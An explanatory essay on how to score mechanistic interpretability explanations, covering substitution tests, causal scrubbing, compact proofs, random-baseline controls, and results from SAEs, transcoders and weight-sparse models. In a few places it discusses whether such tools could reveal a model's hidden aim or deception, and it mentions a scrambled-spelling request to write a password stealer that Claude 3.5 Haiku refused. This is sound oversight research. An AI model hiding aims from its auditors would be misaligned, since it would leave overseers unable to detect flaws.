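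Here p(w) is the original's probability for token w and q(w) is the substitute's. The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it can reveal errors that cancel out in the loss. For example, the original might give the correct token 50% at one position and 20% at another, while the substitute gives 20% and 50%. Their total loss over the two positions is the same, although their predictions differ at both.

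For claim (a), KL divergence is usually better, because an explanation of a network should also reproduce the network's mistakes. A substitute that predicts text better than the original has a lower loss but is a worse account of what the original does.

### Replacing one layer is much easier than replacing sixty

When researchers replace one component with its explanation, the rest of the network still performs most of the computation. Suppose a network has 60 layers, and substituting the explanation of any single layer keeps 98% of performance. If the losses compound, substituting all 60 at once keeps 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, of performance. To keep 95% overall, each layer's explanation would have to keep more than 99.9%.

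Errors don't necessarily multiply. Later layers might correct some of them, or might receive activations so unlike those in training that their output becomes meaningless. Researchers can only find out by making all the substitutions at once, so an optimist who wants to support claim (a) should report that result as well as the average over single layers.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a behaviour affects one token in 10,000. An explanation that omits the behaviour but is perfect everywhere else recovers about 99.99% of the loss, if ablation raises the loss about as much on the affected tokens as on the others. Both this explanation and a complete one would pass a threshold of 99.9%, so a pass is almost no evidence about whether the explanation has missed something dangerous (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

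There is evidence that explanations miss rare things more often than common ones, so this worry is not remote. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. In their more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. They then trained four SAE designs and checked how many of the true features each found.

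All four designs recovered about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth found 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent. SAEs are trained to minimize average error, and learning a feature that rarely appears reduces that error very little. The result comes from artificial data with random feature directions. Real features may be easier to find, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against.

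Scoring each kind of text separately helps when people know what to look for. In a test on 50 million tokens, the omitted behaviour would affect about 5,000, and the explanation would score about 0% on those alone. A skeptic could choose the kinds of text after the optimist has frozen the explanation, and the two could agree to use the lowest score as the result.

To look for behaviours nobody has thought of, researchers can rank the tokens by KL divergence and read the few thousand on which the substitute differs most from the original. They could also score only the tokens that the target model predicts much better than a weaker model does. This would show whether an explanation covers the few places that Nanda thought mattered most. Neither approach works for a behaviour whose trigger is missing from the test text. The methods described earlier for estimating rare events address that problem,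 but they don't measure how complete an explanation is.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation can also get a good score for the wrong reasons, because the substitution test checks a component's output but not how the network produced it. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research developed in 2022, also tests the claimed steps. The group's *Causal Scrubbing* illustrates the method with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D reports whether at least one of them passed, while the third number and component C don't matter.

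If this hypothesis is right, the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should be interchangeable at component A, because the first number exceeds 3 in both. If a researcher runs the network on (5, 6, 7) but inserts A's activation from (8, 0, 4), the answer should stay the same. The researcher can also replace C's activation with one from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and simultaneously makes every swap that the hypothesis permits. If performance falls, the network relies on a distinction or component that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis.

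The swapped activations always come from real inputs. Setting a component to zero may give the rest of the network something it has never encountered, so the resulting damage is weak evidence of whether the component's information mattered. A swapped activation looks normal, but it is related to the current input only in the ways that matter under the hypothesis.

Redwood's researchers tried this on a small network that judged whether strings of brackets were balanced. They believed that two attention heads checked whether the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checked the nesting. They added detailed claims about how the heads obtained this information. On a scale where 100% is the normal network and 0% is its loss after the correct answers have been shuffled, these were the results:

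| Hypothesis | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, plus details of how the first two work | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus details of how the third works | 84% |
| Roles of the three heads, plus all the details | 72% |

The score fell as the claims became more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. The full version combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in one run. Comparing the scores of two explanations of the same network is therefore fair only if the explanations are about equally specific.

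The same researchers also tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue earlier patterns in a text. In a two-layer language model, the simple version recovered only 35% of performance. After they revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and added several other routes for information, it recovered 86%. This was a sound way to improve the hypothesis, but repeatedly adjusting an explanation to raise its score can also fit it to quirks of the test data, so a contest should use fresh text for the final score.

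A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing if two properties always occur together in the data, because the test can't show which one a component detects. Leaving something out can also raise a hypothesis's score. Suppose one part of a network produces a prediction and another part suppresses it when it would be wrong. On text where the prediction is right, the second part can only hurt performance, so a hypothesis that ignores it may score too well. Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis wherever they change the score most, a role the skeptic could take in a dispute with an optimist.

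*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind a related academic approach, in which researchers also make swaps that should change the answer. In the example with three numbers, the input (5, 0, 7) gives "yes". Under the hypothesis, inserting A's activation from an input that begins with 1 should change the answer to "no". Causal scrubbing never includes this swap because it uses only swaps that should have no effect.

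Causal scrubbing made its own developers more skeptical. In a comment under the post, Buck Shlegeris calls its core contribution "negative results about interpretability" and recalls that Redwood gave up interpretability work a few months later. He thinks few others adopted the method partly because it "makes your explanations look bad", and he thinks they deserve to. Another commenter, evidently a member of the team, is more cautious about scores such as 20% and 50%: "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This commenter would have been sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct at 95%, but couldn't say whether one with a much lower score was mostly right but missing some details, or too incomplete to use. Both commenters recommend judging explanations by what people can do with them, as the other three tests do.

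### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing samples inputs, so it can't rule out a failure on inputs it didn't sample. A compact proof can, because it uses an explanation to derive a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity, since a more accurate explanation should give a higher minimum and a simpler one should make the proof take less computation to check.

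Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers trained to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. The short explanation is that the network pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. The copying is unreliable when all four numbers are below about 7, which happens in roughly 0.01% of cases, so this explanation has a gap of the size discussed above.

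A compact proof sets every part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover to whatever values would harm the network most, whereas an ordinary substitution test might set those parts to their averages. The proof counts an input as correct if the network still gets it right.

| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million possible inputs | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
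| Partial explanation | The network's division into three paths, which reduces the inputs to check | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Full explanation | How the network attends and copies | 70.2% | 2 million |

With the partial explanation, the proof took about four million times less computation than brute force, and the guaranteed accuracy fell by less than five percentage points. This is good evidence that the explanation captures something real, because a wrong account of the network would not have produced a useful guarantee. Proofs of the same length also tended to give better guarantees for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

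A poor guarantee is harder to interpret, because the weakness may lie in the proof and not in the explanation. When Gross and colleagues left out a mathematical trick for combining two quantities, the full explanation guaranteed only 34.9%. The guarantee became worthless when they simplified several of the network's matrices separately and assumed that the errors would combine in the worst way, because the limit on the total error was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The errors mostly don't combine that way in the real network, but nobody had a short explanation of why, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there isn't one.

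A large language model has many more layers in which errors can compound, and far too many possible inputs to check them all. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, one of their funders, is attempting something similar. But a guarantee about average accuracy still permits rare failures. Even the 95.3% guarantee would allow the network to be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out a particular danger, researchers would have to define it precisely and prove a limit on how often it occurs.

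### Comparing the score with random controls

Before crediting an explanation with a good score, researchers should check what score a worthless explanation would get. To do this, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had randomized. They then had a language model describe when each feature was active, and measured how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activated it.

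In the larger models, the random networks' features scored nearly the same as the trained networks' features. The descriptions of the random networks' features can still be accurate, because a random network passes on information about which token it is processing, and an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. Only the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, and the standard scores don't reward this difference. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that researchers have found something the network learned.

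Heap and colleagues point out that skeptics can't apply this control directly to loss recovered. A random network predicts text very badly with or without an SAE, so there is almost no performance to recover. For a substitution test, researchers have to leave the network as it is and randomize the explanation instead.

Korznikov and colleagues did something similar with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In some they fixed the feature directions at random values, in others they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start, and in others they randomized what activates each feature. These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

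| Score | Random baseline | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations recovered | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Optimists can object that some of the baselines weren't very random. Where training could move the directions, it had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could choose up to 36% of a direction's squared length. That is a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. But a method that finds the network's real features should still clearly beat such a baseline, and the trained SAEs barely did on these scores.

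A substitution test can include a sham explanation as a control, as in the repair contest. The organizers would give the sham the same size and number of active features as the real explanation, but random content, and tune it just as carefully. Suppose the real explanation recovers 95% of the loss and the sham recovers 90%. In the earlier example, those scores are equivalent to models trained with 6% and 0.5% of the compute, so the five-point gap is large. If the sham also recovered 95%, the real explanation's score would be no evidence that the researchers had understood anything.

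### When several explanations fit equally well

An explanation that scores 100% and beats every sham may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit within it.

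Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. For example, the network might check whether either input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", then combine the results. Most of the explanations contradict one another about which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

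Méloux and colleagues also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the neurons. Both algorithms they tested fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. All 159 passed the test of swaps that should change the answer.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks, so they may allow fewer explanations for each behaviour than these networks do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show it. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from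 ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Published circuits in real language models have a milder form of the problem. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examines six circuits from earlier research. In two of them, the researchers could remove 20% of the connections and the circuit still approximated the model almost as well. The original circuits evidently included parts that the behaviour hardly needed, which was not apparent from their good substitution scores.

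Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A developer who only wants to predict a network's answers can use any explanation that does so correctly. Someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim has a bigger problem, because one explanation of its good behaviour might include that aim and another might not. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, so choosing the simplest doesn't reliably help.

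Researchers can still look for a case where the rival explanations make different predictions, such as an unfamiliar input or the removal of a component that is important in only one of them. They should record both predictions before running the network. If no feasible experiment distinguishes between the explanations, an optimist can claim that both describe the network's behaviour, but not that either describes how the network works.

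## How much of a network current explanations can replace

When researchers replace a component of a network with an explanation of it, published scores range from 98% of the loss recovered to no better than deleting the component. Most of that spread comes from what they replaced, what they put in its place and what they left alone. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. Most tests leave attention alone, and nearly all substitute learned features rather than anything a person has written or could read.

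### One point inside GPT-4

The last section's figure of 10% of GPT-4's training compute comes from an OpenAI experiment in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They replaced the activations at one point, five-sixths of the way through the network, with the SAE's reconstruction, and left every layer unchanged.

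The same SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, with zero ablation as the baseline. Gao and colleagues report this figure in a footnote and prefer the comparison with training compute.

The residual stream is a demanding place to test an SAE, because everything the earlier layers have computed has to pass through it. But an SAE only describes what the network represents at that point. It doesn't explain how the first five-sixths of GPT-4 produced those activations or what the last sixth does with them, so the result doesn't mean that 10% of GPT-4 has been explained. Larger models also needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, and adding features reduced the error more slowly in those models.

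### Every MLP at once

Anthropic's researchers replaced much more of a smaller model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input and can therefore take over its job. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

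MLP output at layer n ≈ sum of the contributions to layer n from active features at layers 1 to n

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token. When this CLT replaced all the MLPs while attention ran normally, the model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. A CLT with 30 million features was less accurate on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% on the research model.

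Because errors build up from layer to layer, the researchers use a different substitute to study individual prompts. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the version described so far a full replacement model. A local replacement model also adds back whatever the CLT got wrong on the prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns at their original values as well. The local model then reproduces the original model's output exactly. This match is no evidence for the explanation, because any CLT, however bad, would produce it.

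The corrections appear in the researchers' diagrams as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no explained cause. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program to steal passwords. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Freezing attention also hides other steps in the model's computation. When a user asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, it chose B, 1945. The diagram showed that the letter B came from the correct option, but not how Haiku identified that option as correct, which it does through attention. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap makes their diagrams "essentially useless".

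### How the two graph scores work

Since a local replacement model always gives the right output, researchers need another way to judge it. They measure how much it depends on error nodes. They first scale the absolute strengths of each node's inputs so that these add up to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The strength of a path is the product of its steps, and this sum covers paths of every length:

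B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) clearly defines the two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over all nodes. Nodes that influence the output more get more weight in this average.

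Suppose every node gets 90% of its input from non-error nodes, so completeness is 90%. The replacement score is then 0.9², or 81%, if every path from the prompt to the output has two steps, but only 35% if every path has ten. A method can therefore raise its replacement score just by producing shorter paths.

CLTs produce shorter paths. For one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a different prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 with a CLT, against 0.78 and 0.37 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the reported replacement scores. This is a rough calculation across two prompts, but it suggests that path length accounts for most of the difference in replacement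 scores.

Some of the shortcuts may be false. Separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT's diagram left this out. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a small logical network whose computation the researchers knew. The CLT replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that matched the network's behaviour, and the usual penalties for using many features encouraged this. So a diagram may score better and be easier to read because it gets the steps wrong.

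Ameisen and colleagues checked the steps by making the same change to activations in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers.

People also see only part of the diagram, because researchers prune it to make it readable. One diagram's completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

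### Written explanations in place of features

None of these scores depends on whether anyone knows what the features mean. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested that knowledge directly on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They replaced only the MLP in the sixth layer.

The researchers first trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. One language model wrote a short explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. Another, Llama 3 8B, read only the explanation and a new text, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be. The researchers rescaled these ratings to match the usual spread of each feature's activations, then fed them into the network.

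| What supplied the MLP's output | Pythia's loss matched a version trained on |
|---|---|
| The transcoder's real activations | 25% of the data |
| Activations predicted from written explanations | 10–15% of the data |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | About the same as with written explanations |

The explanations were therefore almost useless as a substitute. Without the rescaling, the network performed as if it had hardly been trained.

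The main problem was false alarms, in which the predictor switched on features that should have been off. It correctly recognized about 80% of the cases in which a feature was inactive, leaving roughly 6,500 false alarms per token. Even at 99%, there would be more than 300 per token, ten times the number of features that should be on. An explanation such as "the word *stop*" may sound right for a feature that responds only to "don't stop" and "can't stop", but it would activate the feature in far too many places.

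Optimists can fairly object that Llama 3 8B is weak at interpreting explanations and that one-sentence explanations are short. In a 2024 study, Gao and colleagues got slightly better results using short word patterns with gaps as explanations. When substituted at one layer of GPT-2 small, these patterns preserved more than a model of adjacent word pairs would. Natural language autoencoders also recover much of an activation from readable text, though that text is long and often partly false. Readable substitutes work to some extent, but they are far behind learned features, which are already well short of the original network.

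### Networks trained to be readable

OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

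They then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could while still reaching a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They deleted each part by freezing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. When they deleted a circuit and kept everything else, the model did badly on the task.

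A person can understand some of these circuits completely. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

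Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. By the measure used for GPT-4, a sparse model is therefore equivalent to an ordinary model trained with 0.1% to 1% of the compute. The researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day. Freezing deleted parts at their averages is a fairly lenient test, and they say full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

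Researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, using learned translations between their activations. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This is a promising early result on a four-layer model. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of a sparse model's remaining weights can each be explained alone, which isn't true of an ordinary model's weights.

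### Whether the scores rose in 2026

There is no sign of a large improvement in the replacement score since Anthropic's 0.61. The best method in *Cross-Layer TopK* averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts, beating a standard method with the same number of active features by 0.04 and 0.008, respectively. Anthropic's score was for a single prompt on another model, so the two results can't be compared closely.

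Other experiments differed in what they replaced. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) used transcoders on language models, and *DifFRACT* (2026) used them on an image generator. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) included substitutes for attention, while *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) explained only what one round of training changed.

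| Experiment | What the substitutes stood in for | Left alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* | MLPs in models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights | Attention | The smallest model's top token matched on 98.7% of tokens, with prompts from memory tasks |
| *DifFRACT* | 32 MLPs in the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] | The rest of the generator | Layout and style survived, but textures and small objects changed |
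| *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* | MLPs and attention in a chess network, scored one module at a time | All other modules | Each substitute recovered more than 60% of the variation |
| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | The changes that reasoning training made to a model with 7 billion weights | The model from before that training | Disagreement on the top token fell from 39.2% to 9.2% |

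The 98.7% comes from a narrow set of prompts, while Anthropic's 50% comes from varied text with the easy tokens left out, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Such comparisons also depend on whether the substitute includes error terms, which can bring agreement to 100% without explaining anything. Apparently nobody has yet replaced both the attention and the MLPs of a large language model at once, without error terms, and measured the loss on ordinary text.

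Researchers may also have been focusing on the wrong measure by trying to reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction for the output. This substitute reproduced the MLPs' activations less accurately than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. They found the same pattern in other models, so some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting behaviour.

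In 13 public transcoders, features that closely matched a single neuron made up around half of the feature activity in late layers. The remaining features varied more between training runs. This fits Cammarata's claim that neurons are more legible than the field had believed. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were as easy to interpret as transcoder features only at the neurons' strongest activations. A label that ignores weaker activations would probably fail the test that Paulo and Belrose ran.

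Parameter decomposition covers attention layers as well as MLPs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a small language model into a sum of simple pieces. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter on any given input. An adversary then removes the supposedly irrelevant pieces in whatever combination changes the output most, and the output must still stay close to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues report a better balance between accuracy and the number of active pieces than transcoders achieve. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. The adversary makes this a stricter test than most, but the model has only four layers and 67 million weights.

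### What skeptics conclude, and the reply

Skeptics can argue from these results that nearly complete reverse-engineering is far away and may be impossible. GPT-4 performs worse with the SAE inserted, which fits their 2023 warning that an explanation may leave out whatever makes a strong model dangerous. Larger models also take more features to imitate. Even the developers of weight-sparse models accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

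Another worry is that researchers are studying a replacement network instead of the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the dominant practice as interpreting the replacement "as a proxy for the model".

Optimists can reply that auditors and repairers may need only part of a network explained. The Anthropic researcher who found the incriminating documents in 90 minutes needed a few useful features, and an SAE can supply those even if the model would perform badly when run on the SAE's reconstruction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues suggest saving compute "by seeking to understand less", which could mean coupling a sparse model to a leading one only on an important subject such as deception or refusal. The adapters for reasoning models narrow the task in another way, by letting a developer who wants to know what a training run did to a model start with the changes.

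This reply is convincing when the goal is to find a flaw or fix a known one. It doesn't help with showing that a model has no hidden aim, which the skeptics of 2023 already considered the harder task. Even a sparse model trained on examples of deception would cover only the kinds of deception that someone had thought to include.

### How far substitution results should move each side

Suppose researchers replace all the attention layers and MLPs of a large language model with a substitute that has no error terms, and test the result on ordinary text. The substitute passes if it clearly beats a sham explanation and the model performs at least as well as one trained with half the original's compute. In the last section's example, passing requires recovering about 99% of the loss.

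The table applies the odds rule to claim (a), that researchers can reverse-engineer a network almost completely. The last column gives a likelihood ratio for claim (b), that examining a network's internals reveals flaws that the best behavioural testing misses. The probabilities are illustrative judgements and don't come from the studies.

| Result | Chance if (a) is true | Chance if (a) is false | Likelihood ratio for (a) | Optimist, from 80% | Skeptic, from 20% | Likelihood ratio for (b) |
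|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable explanations pass | 15% | 1% | 15 | 98% | 79% | 1.5 |
| Learned features pass, but readable explanations don't | 30% | 15% | 2 | 89% | 33% | 1.2 |
| Learned features pass only for one layer, or only with attention left alone | 35% | 44% | 0.8 | 76% | 17% | 1 |
| Learned features fail even then | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 67% | 11% | 0.9 |

Only the top row should bring a skeptic close to the optimist's starting point. If nobody can reverse-engineer a network almost completely, a readable substitute for the whole network should almost never pass. Learned features get a ratio of only 2, because they can preserve the information a network needs without anyone understanding it. The failures get moderate ratios because today's tools could fall short even if better ones eventually succeed.

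The ratios for auditing stay close to 1 partly because an average over ordinary text reveals almost nothing about a rare flaw. A substitution test also includes no comparison with black-box methods, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that white-box auditors find more flaws than black-box auditors. The ratio in the top row is 1.5 because a readable account of the whole network would at least give white-box auditors much more to search.

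The results so far fit the bottom row best, since the substitutes with a known compute or data equivalent fell well below half even at a single point in the network. The weight-sparse circuits are weak evidence for claim (a). Because the models were small and the tasks easy, the circuits had perhaps a 60% chance of turning out so readable if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, a ratio of about 1.2 in its favor. Multiplying this by the bottom row's ratio for claim (a) gives 0.6, which moves the optimist from 80% to 71% and the skeptic from 20% to 13%. On claim (b), the bottom row's ratio of 0.9 moves them only to 78% and 18%.
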